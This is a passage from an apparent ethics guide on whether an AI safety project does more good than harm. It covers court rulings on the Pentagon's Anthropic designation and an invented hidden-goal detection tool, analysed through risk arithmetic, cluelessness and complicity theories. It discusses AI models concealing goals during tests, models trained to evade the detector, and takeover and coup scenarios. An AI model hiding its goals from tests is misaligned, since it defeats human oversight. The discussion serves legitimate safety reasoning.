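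The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), decided two to one on September 25. The law in that case covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate how a product works, whatever the motive. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and the majority noted that Anthropic's restrictions had stopped government users more than once. The majority also held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI policy. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, thought Congress had meant to stop threats such as foreign sabotage, not an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products.

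The courts seem to disagree about how much control Anthropic has, mostly because they were looking at different stages. Lin found that Anthropic can't see, change or switch off a model the Pentagon is already running. The D.C. majority worried about what the company trains into a model before delivery. Both can be right, although Lin also pointed out that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before using it.

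The case gives some support to people who fear the power of companies. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that officials accountable to the president and the public should make decisions about war, and that a supplier able to withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it intends no sabotage. A Pentagon official testified that Anthropic had offered to allow exceptions to its two limits, but only if the military called the company for permission in real time. It would be strange to let an unelected executive make that decision during a battle. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operations, and the Pentagon could avoid having to call for permission by using another supplier. Switching would be much harder if only one company made the best models.

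The case supports worries about state power at least as strongly. The government threatened to force the company to cooperate and tried to cut it off from customers whose work had nothing to do with the military, rather than simply changing suppliers. Both disputed uses would also let a government act with fewer willing people, since autonomous weapons replace soldiers and AI surveillance replaces analysts. The Pentagon asked only for lawful uses, but that is limited protection if the law does not yet address what AI can do.

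The D.C. ruling also creates a problem for one safeguard that Davidson and colleagues propose. They want AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, even if a head of state orders it. Under the majority's reasoning, a company that trains refusals into a model against the Pentagon's wishes risks losing its military business. A legislature could solve much of this by writing the refusals into law, so that neither a company nor a defence secretary would decide alone.

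The dispute also shows why it matters who else can object. Anthropic could refuse, speak to the press and sue because it was a separate company. If a single national project had built the model, its managers would have worked for the government that made the demand, and the public might never have heard of the demand. Contract terms proved a weak safeguard. The Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025, while both restrictions were in force, and demanded their removal that autumn.

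On October 13, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its ruling, arguing that the decision turns a law against hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor" (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The administration opposed the request on November 18, saying the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The full court had not decided whether to rehear the case by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it probably would, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. In the meantime the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work, but Lin's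 judgment blocks the wider boycott.

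## Combining estimates when the overall sign is uncertain

A team that has estimated a project's benefit and its three harms still has to put them on one scale. In an invented example, five people spend a year building a tool that detects hidden goals, which an AI model pursues but conceals during tests. The numbers are all illustrative, and the unit is the micro-risk, a one-in-a-million change in the probability of catastrophe.

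The team expects the tool to remove 20 micro-risks, mostly because developers could use it to catch a dangerous model before release. But developers may release other models sooner because the tool finds nothing wrong with them. If this makes powerful AI arrive half a day earlier, and each day adds 10 micro-risks, it adds 5. Criminals could adapt the tool to find and remove whatever makes an open-weight model refuse harmful requests, which adds 4. A head of state planning a coup could use it to check that the army's AI systems are loyal to nobody else, which adds 3.

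net benefit = 20 − (5 + 4 + 3) = 8

ratio of benefit to harm = 20 / 12 ≈ 1.7

On these figures the project lowers the chance of catastrophe by 8 in a million, though under some moral views a benefit-to-harm ratio of 1.7 would be too low. People tend to be optimistic about their own plans. If the true benefit is half the estimate of 20, the net is 10 − 12 = −2, and the project does more harm than good. The project breaks even at a benefit of 12, so the team only needs to know whether the true benefit is above that.

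The same check works for every input:

| Input | Estimate | Net if halved | Net if doubled | Value at which the net is zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit | 20 | −2 | +28 | 12 |
| Acceleration | 5 | +10.5 | +3 | 13 |
| Misuse | 4 | +10 | +4 | 12 |
| Concentration of power | 3 | +9.5 | +5 | 11 |

The sign of the total depends most on the benefit estimate. It would change if the benefit were 40% lower, whereas any single harm would have to be at least 2.6 times its estimate. If the team has one more week for research, it should probably spend it asking developers whether they would use the tool and what they would do about a bad result. Smaller errors can also matter in combination, since the net is exactly zero if the benefit is 25% lower and the harms are 25% higher.

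### The chance that the work achieves nothing

Paul Christiano thinks that when people seriously try to do good, the risk that their work doesn't matter is typically far more important than the risk that it does net harm. The predictable side effects people worry about usually seem to him too small to outweigh the benefit, unless the work was pointless anyway. He makes exceptions for attempts to gain political power and for work that undermines other people's plans, and he has some sympathy for extreme caution in biosecurity, where it seems easier to make things worse than better.

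His reason is partly that even if he tried full-time to speed up AI, he would be a small part of that effort, whereas he is a much larger part of the effort to make AI safe. Someone who discussed this with him replied that if safety researchers are right about AI when most of the field is wrong, the same insight might let them speed it up more than an equal number of other researchers would.

In the example, the benefit of 20 could be the average of a 50% chance that the tool works and removes 40 micro-risks and a 50% chance that it fails and removes none. Raising the chance of success to 75% would add 10 micro-risks of benefit, while halving all three harms would save only 6, so Christiano's advice about where to look fits this project well. But a failed tool may still do harm, because developers may trust a test that detects nothing and release models sooner. The net is then as low as −12.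 The chance that an ambiguous project achieves nothing is therefore also a reason to worry that it will do harm.

### Choosing the inputs

Informed people disagree widely about how likely an AI takeover is. One expert told 80,000 Hours that no plan exists for surviving AGI, while the UN's scientific panel does not predict a severe loss of control. A single figure would hide this disagreement, which can change whether the project is expected to do more good than harm.

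Suppose the tool would prevent one in 5,000 takeovers. At a 10% chance of takeover, this gives the original benefit of 20 micro-risks. If a day of acceleration is dangerous only because of takeover, its harm also rises and falls with the chance of takeover, while the harms from misuse and concentration of power stay at 7 micro-risks in total.

| Chance of takeover | Benefit | Acceleration | Misuse and power | Net |
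|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4 | 1 | 7 | −4 |
| 10% | 20 | 5 | 7 | +8 |
| 50% | 100 | 25 | 7 | +68 |

The project breaks even at a takeover risk of about 4.7%, so two people who agree on everything else about the tool can disagree about whether to build it. They will argue more productively if they know that the disagreement comes from their estimates of that risk.

Each member of the team should write down an estimate before hearing the others'. Suppose their estimates of the benefit are 2, 8, 15, 25 and 50. The mean is 20, but without the person who said 50 it is 12.5, barely above break-even. The team should find out what that person knows, or has overlooked, before using the mean. If all five took their figures from the same report, the team in effect has only one estimate.

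Errors in different inputs can also have a common cause. Suppose the estimate of the benefit is typically off by 8, and the estimate of each harm by 2. If the errors are independent, the typical error in the net is

√(8² + 2² + 2² + 2²) ≈ 8.7

and, if the errors follow a bell curve, there is about an 18% chance that a project with an estimated net of 8 is really harmful. But a team that has too much faith in the developers will overestimate the benefit and underestimate every harm. In the worst case these errors simply add up to 14, and the chance rises to 28%. A team that overestimates how many people will use the tool makes a less dangerous mistake, because it exaggerates both the benefit and the harms. If the errors move together perfectly, the typical error in the net is only 2.

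Adding micro-risks also assumes all catastrophes are equally bad. Someone who thinks a permanent dictatorship would be half as bad as extinction should count the 3 micro-risks from concentration of power as 1.5, or as 9 if they think it would be three times as bad, which would leave a net of 2.

Finally, high estimates are usually too high, especially if the team chose this project because it looked best among several. A standard correction moves the estimate toward the average for similar projects:

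adjusted estimate = w × estimate + (1 − w) × average

The weight w is the variance in true benefit among projects, divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the estimation errors. If the two variances are equal, w is one half. With an average benefit of 5, the estimate of 20 then falls to 12.5, and the net to 0.5. The team should correct its estimates of the harms in the same way. Nobody has good data on the average benefit of such projects, so the correction is a guess, but making no correction means assuming that the team's estimates have no error.

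### When nobody can justify a single probability

These methods help when people are unsure which numbers are right. But some philosophers think that for many important effects, no particular number is reasonable.

The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), starts with an easier case. Helping an old lady across the road slightly delays other people, which changes who meets whom and which children they conceive. What those children do will almost certainly matter more than the help itself, so in hindsight the good deed is about as likely to have made the world worse as better. (Christiano similarly guesses that half of well-intentioned actions make the world worse.) But for every way helping could lead to a murderous dictator, there is an equally plausible way not helping could. Greaves argues that such possibilities deserve equal probabilities, so they cancel out in the expected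 value.

She calls a case "complex" when there are specific reasons to expect good long-run effects, specific reasons to expect bad ones, and no clear way to weigh them against each other. Her example is a charity that distributes malaria nets. Saving children's lives affects population size, but it is unclear whether the population ends up larger or smaller in the long run, or whether a larger one would be good. The arguments on the two sides are not symmetric, so we cannot assume they cancel out.

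The invented project has the same structure. The tool could get developers into the habit of checking for hidden goals. It could also lead them to train each model until the tool stops finding anything, and a model trained that way might only learn to hide its goals better. Both outcomes are plausible for specific reasons, and we have no reason to assume they are equally likely.

Greaves explores the idea that people in such cases should hold a whole set of probabilities instead of one. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, takes this further. He calls it naive to reply that we can simply maximise expected value, because our evidence may not support the precise probabilities this requires. He thinks we can't rule out a more permissive principle, the maximality rule:

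prefer A to B only if A has the higher expected value under every probability in the set

Suppose the benefit of the tool is either 20 or 10, and p is the probability that it is 20. The expected net is

8p − 2(1 − p) = 10p − 2

which is zero when p is 20%. If every value of p from 30% to 60% is reasonable, the net lies between +1 and +4, and the rule favours the project even though nobody knows p. But if the reasonable values run from 10% to 60%, the net lies between −1 and +4. The rule then gives no preference, and the team may either build the tool or stay away.

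Mogensen argues that comparisons between charities often end this way, because tiny changes in the chance of human extinction outweigh the effects we can measure. Working directly to prevent extinction doesn't clearly avoid the problem, because he finds no good evidence that such efforts, including work on AI, achieve their ultimate aims, and he doesn't expect any. He can't prove that reasonable probabilities vary so widely, and appeals to intuition instead. He is inclined to believe the usual conclusions about which causes are best, but doesn't know how to defend them without understating our uncertainty.

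The maximality rule has a strange consequence, which Mogensen takes from the philosopher Adam Elga. One bet pays $15 if some claim is false and costs $10 if it is true, and another does the reverse. Taking both guarantees a $5 gain. But if the claim's probability could reasonably be anything from 10% to 80%, each bet has a negative expected value somewhere in that range, so the rule allows someone to refuse both. In the same way, a funder who considers ambiguous projects one at a time could reject a whole set that would be good under every view. A stricter rule, which chooses the option with the best worst-case expected value, handles the bets better, but it would reject the tool because its worst-case value of −1 is lower than the zero from doing nothing. Mogensen replies that rationality surely doesn't require people to act as if the worst estimate were correct.

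In *Cluelessness*, DiGiovanni (2026) draws the more radical conclusion that nobody is justified in preferring any action to another on the basis of its total consequences. He argues that many possible outcomes haven't occurred to anyone, and that those we can think of, such as "misaligned AI takes over", are too vague to value precisely. People who try to improve the distant future also keep discovering considerations that make a seemingly good project look bad. He thinks other values, such as honesty and compassion, can still guide us.

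In August 2026 an essay contest invited people to refute this argument. Aldred (2026), in *Results cluelessness critiques competition*, reports that it drew 76 entries, none of which significantly changed the judges' minds. Two of the three judges were DiGiovanni and Mogensen, so the result is weak evidence that the argument is sound, though it suggests that no simple refutation exists.

### Replies, tested on the example

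#### Using best guesses anyway

Greaves concedes that the right response may be to settle on a probability and act on it. DiGiovanni lists Lewis (2023), *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, among those who defend this view on the grounds that precise probabilities lead to better decisions in practice and that our intuitions are at least slightly better than chance. A commenter on *Announcing* (Tremlett and Aldred, 2026), the post that opened the contest, adds that a probability only has to be as precise as the decision requires.

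With p at 50%, the tool's expected net value is +3, so the team should go ahead. DiGiovanni objects that choosing one number when many are equally reasonable is arbitrary. Such choices can have practical consequences. Greaves (2020) notes in a talk that if one donor guesses that a larger population is good and another guesses that it is bad, they may spend their money cancelling out each other's efforts. Likewise, one funder might pay for the detection tool while another, who puts p at 10%, pays for a campaign against its use.

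On the other hand, people choose degrees, jobs and whether to have children in the same way, as Greaves points out, and few feel paralysed. DiGiovanni replies that we understand everyday decisions much better and have a record of success with them. That seems right, but it supports a more moderate conclusion about the tool. Whether developers will use it and act on the results is an ordinary question that people can investigate, unlike whether it will improve the world over thousands of years. A best guess seems defensible if it rests mainly on the ordinary question, and much less so if it depends on the distant future.

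Magnus Vinding, whose essay shared second place in the contest, proposes a compromise in which one option can be better than another to some degree. Vinding's formula, as Aldred reports it, divides the difference between the midpoints of two options' expected value ranges by the sum of the ranges' half-widths. The tool's net value ranges from −1 to +4, so its midpoint is 1.5 and its half-width is 2.5. Staying away is worth exactly zero, so the tool's score is 1.5 / 2.5 = 0.6. A score of 1 or more would mean that even the worst estimate isn't negative. The score is more informative than "no verdict", but one judge worried that nobody can say where the range ends. If the lowest reasonable net value were −3, the score would fall to 0.14.

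#### Setting aside what nobody can estimate

Another common response is to ignore the effects we are clueless about. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) develops two precise versions of this idea. In the "bottom-up" version, we leave out every affected person for whom we can't tell whether an option is better or worse, and add up the effects on everyone else.

For the tool, the answer depends on what the team leaves out. If the team can't estimate misuse or concentration of power, the total is 20 − 5 = +15. If it can't estimate anything to do with takeover, it leaves out both the benefit and the acceleration, and the remaining harms total −7. People who want to build the tool will naturally find the harms harder to estimate. Kollin and colleagues' focus on individuals makes the grouping less arbitrary, but the judges doubted that it would settle many real cases.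 DiGiovanni adds that anyone who accepts this approach should arguably work on problems with near-term effects, which would rule out many projects meant to prevent a distant catastrophe.

DiGiovanni argues against the related idea that unforeseen good and bad effects cancel out. DiGiovanni's reason is that discovering a new effect should also change our view of those still undiscovered, so the balance was never exact. A team that realises developers might train models against its detector, for example, has a reason to suspect other unforeseen effects of the same kind.

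#### Preferring options that are good on many views

The team can look for a version of the project that is good on every view, so that it doesn't have to decide which view is right. Suppose it gives the tool only to independent testers who agree not to use it in training. The benefit falls to 16, because some developers' models go untested. Acceleration falls to 2 and misuse to 1, but concentration of power rises to 4, because the team now decides who may use the tool. The net is 16 − 7 = +9. If the benefit is half as large, the net is 8 − 7 = +1. This version is better than both the original project and staying away, whichever estimate of the benefit is right.

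A smaller version of a project isn't automatically safer in this sense. Suppose a half-sized project would have a net value of +3 if the team's estimate of the benefit is right and −1.5 if the benefit is half as large. Tossing a coin between the full project (+8 or −2) and no project gives +4 or −1 on average, which is better in both cases. The essay that won first prize argues that even people who use a set of probabilities rather than a single one can rule out options like the half-sized project. One judge found the argument neat but warned against giving much weight to the options it doesn't rule out. Staying at a relatively responsible AI laboratory might be the best choice on one reasonable view and terrible on another view that favours leaving to campaign for a pause.

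A funder can also combine projects, so that each one offsets the other's risks. A commenter on Greaves's talk suggests pairing malaria nets with family planning, in case the nets make the population too large. The funder of the detection tool could likewise support defences against misuse of open-weight models. A funder can rarely offset every risk, and someone may always think of a view on which the combination is bad. But looking for a better version of the project seems the most useful of the responses to cluelessness, because it can improve the decision even if the philosophical dispute never ends.

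#### Buying information first

The team could also run a small pilot first. Suppose again that the tool has a 50% chance of working, with a net of 40 − 12 = +28 if it works and −12 if it doesn't. Building it without a pilot has an expected net of +8. If a pilot showed for certain whether the tool works, the team could stop if it doesn't. The expected net would then be 0.5 × 28 = +14, a gain of 6 micro-risks from the information.

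Real pilots make mistakes. If this one gives the right answer 80% of the time, a bad result still leaves a 20% chance that the tool works:

0.2 × 28 − 0.8 × 12 = −4

The team should stop after a bad result. After a good result, the expected net is 0.8 × 28 − 0.2 × 12 = +20. Good and bad results are equally likely, so the expected net with the pilot is 10, only 2 more than without it. A pilot that is right 70% of the time would be worth nothing, because the expected net after a bad result would be zero and going ahead would be as good as stopping.

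The pilot can also reduce the project's benefit by delaying it. With the 80% pilot, the expected benefit is 16 micro-risks, so a delay that loses a tenth of it removes 1.6 and leaves a gain of just 0.4. The pilot may also do some harm of its own, although the team can reduce this by not publishing the method until it has decided whether to go ahead.

Funders can also pay for information. Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy once wrote that whenever he investigated an AI-related project, he concluded that it was nearly as likely to be harmful as beneficial, so he mostly funded things like producing new knowledge and training talented people. This makes sense if it improves later decisions, but training people has risks too, since some of them go on to work on capabilities. Information also can't answer every question. A pilot can show whether the tool finds hidden goals the team has planted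 in a model, but not whether humanity's long-run future will be good.

### Could preventing extinction increase suffering?

That last question leads to an objection to AI safety work in general. In the forum discussion *Why does (any particular) AI safety work reduce s-risks*, MichaelStJules (2021) asks whether such work could increase s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. An AI that wiped out humanity might have no interest in creating conscious beings, so the future might contain very little suffering. If people survive and spread through space, they could create far more suffering than exists today.

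An AI safety researcher in the discussion replied by comparing AI development to throwing a dart. The bullseye is a future of peace and prosperity, some other parts of the board are futures full of suffering, and missing the board leads to an empty universe. Better aim could make things worse if we would otherwise miss the board. But the researcher expects developers to hit the board even without special safety work, since they all want their AI to do roughly what they intend. In that case, better aim makes suffering less likely. MichaelStJules was not convinced, because an AI closer to human values might create many more conscious beings, and other powerful agents might threaten to make them suffer.

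Another participant argued that survival would give humanity time for a "long reflection", in which people could work out what matters, including how to reduce suffering. This helps only if the survivors use the time that way, and they may not if a dictator controls the AI.

The example shows how strong the objection would have to be. Suppose that every catastrophe from takeover or misuse would be an extinction without suffering, and that the average future after survival is worth a fraction s of a good one. The benefit and the harms from acceleration and misuse then all shrink by the same factor. Concentration of power stays at 3, because humanity survives a dictatorship:

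net = 20s − 5s − 4s − 3 = 11s − 3

The project is harmful if s is below about 0.27. If one surviving future in 20 contains astronomical suffering and the rest are good, s falls that low only if the terrible future is about 14 times as bad as a good one is good. Someone who gives much more weight to suffering than to happiness could easily accept that ratio, but many other people would not, and the team can't settle the disagreement by measuring anything.

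The safety researcher also compared safety work to preparing for a new board game. A team that studies the rules for an hour may still choose a bad strategy, but it is more likely to win than a team that throws the rulebook away. The comparison is a good reply to the idea that nobody can know whether they are helping. It is less convincing for published work, which others may use for purposes the researcher opposes.

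The researcher proposed dividing projects into those that are good on some reasonable views and harmless on all the others, and those that are harmful on some views. MichaelStJules thought much more of the field's work belongs in the second group. The worry is greatest for research on making AI learn and pursue human values in full, since a small error could produce an AI that cares about conscious beings in the wrong way. The detection tool doesn't give an AI any values, and it might catch a system whose hidden goals would cause suffering. But it also makes human survival more likely, so someone who thinks survival would be bad on balance has reason to oppose it.

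## Moral limits on doing harm for a greater good

According to its team's estimates, the detection tool removes 20 micro-risks and adds 12. Many people think a net benefit like this is not enough to make an action right. If a surgeon killed a healthy patient and used the organs to save five others, almost everyone would condemn the surgeon, even though four more people would be alive. Consequentialists, who think only the results of an action matter morally, have to explain this by pointing to further results, such as patients' fear of hospitals. Under other moral theories, some ways of causing harm are wrong even if they prevent a greater harm.

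### George and the weapons laboratory

The philosopher Bernard Williams invented a case much closer to a career decision. He used it in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (Smart and Williams, 1973) to attack utilitarianism, the best-known consequentialist theory. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry. His health is poor, he can't find work, and the family's reliance on his wife's job is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a post in a laboratory that does research on chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the post will go to a chemist who has no such scruples and would probably advance the research faster.

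Utilitarians judge actions by total well-being, so they should tell George to take the job, because his family would gain and the research would slow down. Williams thinks this answer is wrong, and he also objects to the reasoning behind it. Under utilitarianism, people are as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do, which Williams calls negative responsibility. This means that the other chemist's plans determine what George must do, even if he has to work against a cause he has built his life around. Williams considers this an attack on George's integrity, by which he means the connection between a person's actions and their deepest convictions.

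Williams doesn't think that integrity always decides the matter. In his second case, a traveller named Jim meets soldiers who are about to shoot 20 villagers. Their captain offers to free 19 if Jim shoots one himself. Williams thinks the utilitarian is probably right that Jim should accept. He suggests that the cases may differ because the villagers are real people standing in front of Jim, while other victims may be hypothetical, far away or not yet born. Most of the people an AI project might harm are more like George's potential victims than the villagers Jim meets.

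Some consequentialists would call George squeamish for refusing the job when someone else will then make the weapons faster. Williams replies that George's reluctance is a judgment that the work is wrong, not just an unpleasant feeling. Other consequentialists look for less obvious harms in taking the job. 80,000 Hours lists several, including damage to the person's character and reputation, and the example set for people with worse motives. Williams distrusts such arguments because people accept very weak evidence for these effects when the effects support the respectable answer. His suspicion seems fair in George's case, since hardly anyone is watching him, but it is less convincing for AI safety, where one group's behaviour can affect how officials and companies treat the others.

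Integrity is a limited guide because a person's deepest convictions can be mistaken. It can also favour working on a project that may do harm. An engineer who has spent ten years trying to prevent an AI catastrophe might betray their convictions by refusing to build the detection tool. So integrity may help the engineer decide which work they can do in good conscience, but it doesn't give the people at risk a reason to accept the danger.

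The team's position is like George's in one important way, since someone less careful may do similar work if the team stays away. But George would do good mainly by working slowly at a laboratory that exists to develop weapons, while the team does good by working well on a tool that exists to prevent a catastrophe. The weapons research would continue even if George refused, but if the team refuses, the tool may never be built, in which case it would bring neither benefits nor harms.

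### Doing harm and failing to prevent it

Most people think it is worse to kill someone than to let someone die. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* reports that consequentialists deny such a difference and almost all their opponents affirm it. In *The paralysis argument*, MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) point out that the usual view also needs a second principle. Suppose a driver hurrying to save five people from a rising tide can reach them in time only by running over someone on the path. The driver would actively save the five, so this is not just a choice between doing and allowing harm. To explain why the driver must stop, we have to say that the reasons against harming people are stronger than the reasons for helping them.

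This principle can change the verdict on the tool. If a unit of harm that the team does counts as much as w units of harm that it prevents, the weighted result is

20 − 12w

which is zero when w is about 1.67. Someone who thinks that doing harm is twice as bad as failing to prevent it gets −4 and should oppose the project.

The team could object that it does none of this harm itself, because developers, criminals and heads of state would make their own choices. MacAskill and Mogensen answer with the case of an arms trader who can sell weapons to a brutal dictator. If the trader refuses, a competitor will make the sale. Most people think the trader should still refuse, even though the dictator's soldiers would do the killing. The case shows that another person's choice doesn't always excuse the supplier, though such choices may still matter. The arms trader also knows what the buyer will do,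 while the team knows only what some users might do.

Smart makes a more basic objection, that people who follow a rule when breaking it would prevent suffering seem to care more about the rule than about the people suffering. This objection is serious if the team's estimates are right. A defender of the rule can reply that the people harmed are not simply a loss to be weighed against the benefit to others, and that the team has no special right to choose who bears the danger.

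### Would a rule against harm forbid almost everything?

MacAskill and Mogensen argue that a strict rule against causing harm leads to an absurd conclusion. Driving to the supermarket, like helping the old lady across the road in Greaves's example, can change which children other people have. Some of those children will later cause or prevent fatal accidents, so over many generations a single trip may cause and prevent a great many deaths.

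Since nobody can foresee these deaths, suppose the driver expects to cause 1,000 and prevent 1,000. For a consequentialist they cancel out, as in Greaves's easier case. But if causing a death is twice as bad as preventing one is good, the result is 1,000 − 2,000 = −1,000, and the benefit of buying groceries is too small to make up for that. People who stay at home also affect the future, but MacAskill and Mogensen think they mostly allow things to happen rather than make them happen. If so, the rule would require people to do as little as possible.

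"The Paralysis Argument" compares a driver to someone holding a sealed box of magic dice. They earn $1 for rolling, but a low roll will save a life and a high roll will kill someone. Most people who accept a rule against doing harm would refuse to roll, but by the same reasoning they should also refuse to drive.

MacAskill and Mogensen's solution is to accept a very demanding duty to improve the long-run future. Actions with that aim may have expected long-run benefits large enough to justify the unforeseeable harms. This may favour AI safety projects over shopping, but only if the projects' benefits are large enough, which the team doesn't know.

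Unruh (2023) offers a less demanding solution in *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences*. On this view, doing harm is worse than allowing it only if the action, judged in advance, raises somebody's risk of harm. The distant effects of a trip to the supermarket don't raise any particular person's risk, because they are as likely to help that person as to harm them.

MacAskill and Mogensen give a counterexample to this kind of answer. A community could buy an ambulance whose software prevents it from braking for a pedestrian whenever stopping would lead to more deaths among the patients on board. Everyone might be safer overall, since everyone is equally likely to be a pedestrian or a patient. MacAskill and Mogensen still think it would be wrong for the community to use it.

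The ambulance seems different from the supermarket trip because its buyers know exactly how it will kill people. So a rule against harm need not lead to paralysis if it covers only harms that someone has a specific reason to expect. Such a rule would permit shopping, but it would still apply to the detection tool, whose team has already identified who might misuse it and how.

### Harm as a means and harm as a side effect

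The surgeon who kills one patient to save five others needs that patient's organs. By contrast, a pilot who bombs an ammunition factory to shorten a war may foresee that civilians will die, but their deaths don't help to destroy the factory. Many people who condemn the surgeon would allow the bombing if it saved far more lives than it took. In *Doing Harm Through Law?*, MacAskill uses this difference to defend taking some harmful jobs for a greater good. He accepts that the good must be much larger than the harm, since it doesn't seem right to kill 100 civilians to save 101 others.

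He also thinks that a person who does less harm than their replacement would is like someone who diverts a runaway trolley from five people towards one. His real-life example is Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis, deliberately made them inefficient, and used the profits to save about 1,200 Jews. Schindler's case shows that working for an immoral organisation can be admirable. It doesn't follow that George should take the weapons job, because Schindler knew whom he was saving, while George has only a colleague's opinion about how fast another chemist would work.

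MacAskill's account of intention is also too lenient in his example of a lawyer who helps a drug company stop the sale of cheap generic medicines and gives much of her salary to the poor. He calls the harm a side effect because she would prefer to earn the same money without it. But a kidnapper might also prefer to receive the ransom without kidnapping anyone. The lawyer succeeds at her job only if the sales stop, so it is hard to see the harm as a side effect of her work.

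A better test is to ask whether the plan would still work if the harm didn't happen. The detection tool passes because it would catch just as many dangerous models if no criminal ever adapted it, and the team would be glad if it never led developers to release anything sooner. But suppose another team lets an AI agent damage a hospital's computers so that frightened politicians will pass a safety law. That plan depends on the damage, so the team would be using the patients as a means to get the law passed.

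Intentions affect what people will do next, even though, as critics usually object, they make no difference to the victims. A person who dies in an attack with an AI-designed virus is no better off because a safety team never wanted it to happen. But a team that needs the harm has a reason to make sure it occurs, whereas a team that regards it as a side effect has a reason to reduce it. Anyone who calls a harm a side effect should therefore be able to say what they have done to prevent it.

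### Risk without consent

People can agree to many risks. A patient who consents to surgery knows that the surgeon may make a mistake, and a poker player knows that they may lose. But nobody outside the team has agreed to the 12 micro-risks that the tool adds.

William Saunders, who worked on alignment at OpenAI for three years before resigning, argues in *Principles for the AGI Race* (2024) that people making decisions that could cause a disaster can't get everyone's consent, so they should instead seek the broadest legitimate authority they can get under the circumstances. At the very least, they should involve people who have no money or power at stake. He adds that those who have spent years building something can't be trusted to think critically about its dangers, even if they were trying to make it safe.

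A commenter on *Principles for the AGI Race* doubts that broader authority is always better, because large groups are often confused and settle for the lowest common denominator. Public pressure can also lead organisations to manage their image rather than tell the truth. Someone who appears to be Saunders replies that the principle was probably too idealistic, but asks whether decision-makers are trying to include more people at all. That is a reasonable standard for a five-person team, which could easily show its plan to a few independent experts and to critics of the companies that would use the tool.

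Consent is also a problem for people who want to stop AI development. Some of them argue that if anyone builds superhuman AI, everyone will die. The philosopher Nick Bostrom replies that one could equally say everyone will die if nobody builds it. He means that people also lose something if a technology that might have saved them never arrives, and those who delay it haven't asked for their consent either. This weakens the idea that doing nothing is always the respectful choice, but it doesn't give a small group permission to choose for everyone, since the same argument would also justify asking more people.

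The team might claim that everyone would agree if they understood the numbers. Suppose, for simplicity, that every catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive. The tool would then cause an expected 96,000 deaths and prevent 160,000. Each person's chance of dying would fall by 8 in a million, so each would have a selfish reason to accept, even though the totals make it sound like sacrificing some people for others. On Unruh's view, doing harm would then be no worse than allowing it, because nobody's overall risk would rise.

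This is probably the best moral argument for the tool, but it assumes that the estimates are right and that the benefits reach the same people as the harms. A dissident in a dictatorship may gain little from a safer chatbot and lose a great deal if the army's AI becomes perfectly loyal. If that dissident's total risk goes up, the team can't appeal to the average risk. The ambulance example also remains a problem for anyone who thinks lowering everyone's risk is always enough.

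### Complicity in what others do

A person is complicit in somebody else's wrong if they make a secondary contribution that helps to cause it, or could have done so. Lepora and Goodin (2017), in *On complicity and compromise*, distinguish complicity from cooperating in a wrong, which makes all the participants fully responsible, and from involvement that has no causal effect, such as pardoning a crime that is entirely in the past.

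Complicity comes in degrees. *Do Doctors Have a Responsibility to Challenge the Distorting Influence of Commerce* (Stanbury, Kerridge and colleagues, 2024) sets out Lepora and Goodin's three groups of factors and applies them to fertility doctors. The last column of the table applies them to criminals who adapt the detection tool.

| Factor | What to ask | The tool's team |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Was the contribution voluntary? Did the contributor know, or should they have known, that they were contributing and that the result was wrong? | High, because the team chose the work and foresaw this use |
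| Contribution | How central, direct and reversible was it? When did it happen? Did the contributor help to plan the wrong or respond to the wrongdoer's wishes? | Moderate, because the team can't recall published code, but criminals must adapt it themselves |
| Shared purpose | How far do the two sides' aims overlap, how strongly do they hold them, and do these aims guide what they do? | None |

*Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a summary of their theory, adds the badness of the main wrong as a factor. It also notes that people can deserve blame even if they share none of the wrongdoer's aims. Good intentions therefore reduce the team's complicity but don't remove it.

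Being replaceable may not remove a person's complicity either. *An ethical defense of safer supply*, a paper about drug policy, describes a theory on which someone who sells a gun to a murderer is complicit even if the murderer could have bought one elsewhere. If this theory is right, the earlier calculation of how much harm Ana adds compared with Tom measures only part of what matters, because she may be complicit in all 10 units of harm even if she adds only 2.

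Someone can become complicit in a harmful industry even by improving it. *Genome Editing in Livestock, Complicity, and the Technological Fix Objection* considers scientists who would edit farm animals' genes so that the animals feel less pain. The paper argues that this is likely to help factory farming continue, but that supporters of the editing who want to abolish factory farming are less to blame than those who share the industry's aims. A safety team that makes a reckless company's models look acceptable could be in a similar position.

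Refusing to take part in a harmful practice to avoid complicity may leave the victims worse off. If factory farming will continue anyway, the animals might prefer to feel less pain. Stanbury and colleagues partly answer this objection by arguing that complicity makes people blameworthy only provisionally, before other considerations are weighed. It creates a duty to respond, for instance by objecting, reducing one's contribution, or openly explaining it. In one of their examples, a clinic advertises unproven treatments and urges its doctors to use them routinely. The clinic depends on its doctors to provide most of these treatments, so a doctor who offers them can't just blame the board. Similarly, the tool's team could limit who receives the code and publish its reasons. It shouldn't try to avoid blame by choosing not to find out who uses the tool.

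Complicity also requires someone else to do wrong. A developer who releases a model a little sooner after an honest test may have acted reasonably, so the 5 micro-risks from acceleration, the largest of the three harms, may not involve complicity. The team still has to count them as harm it helps to cause.

### How much more good than harm?

These differences don't show how much extra good would be enough. 80,000 Hours' rough procedure for deciding whether to take a harmful job compares the total benefits with the total harms, including hidden ones.

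| Benefits divided by harms | What the procedure advises |
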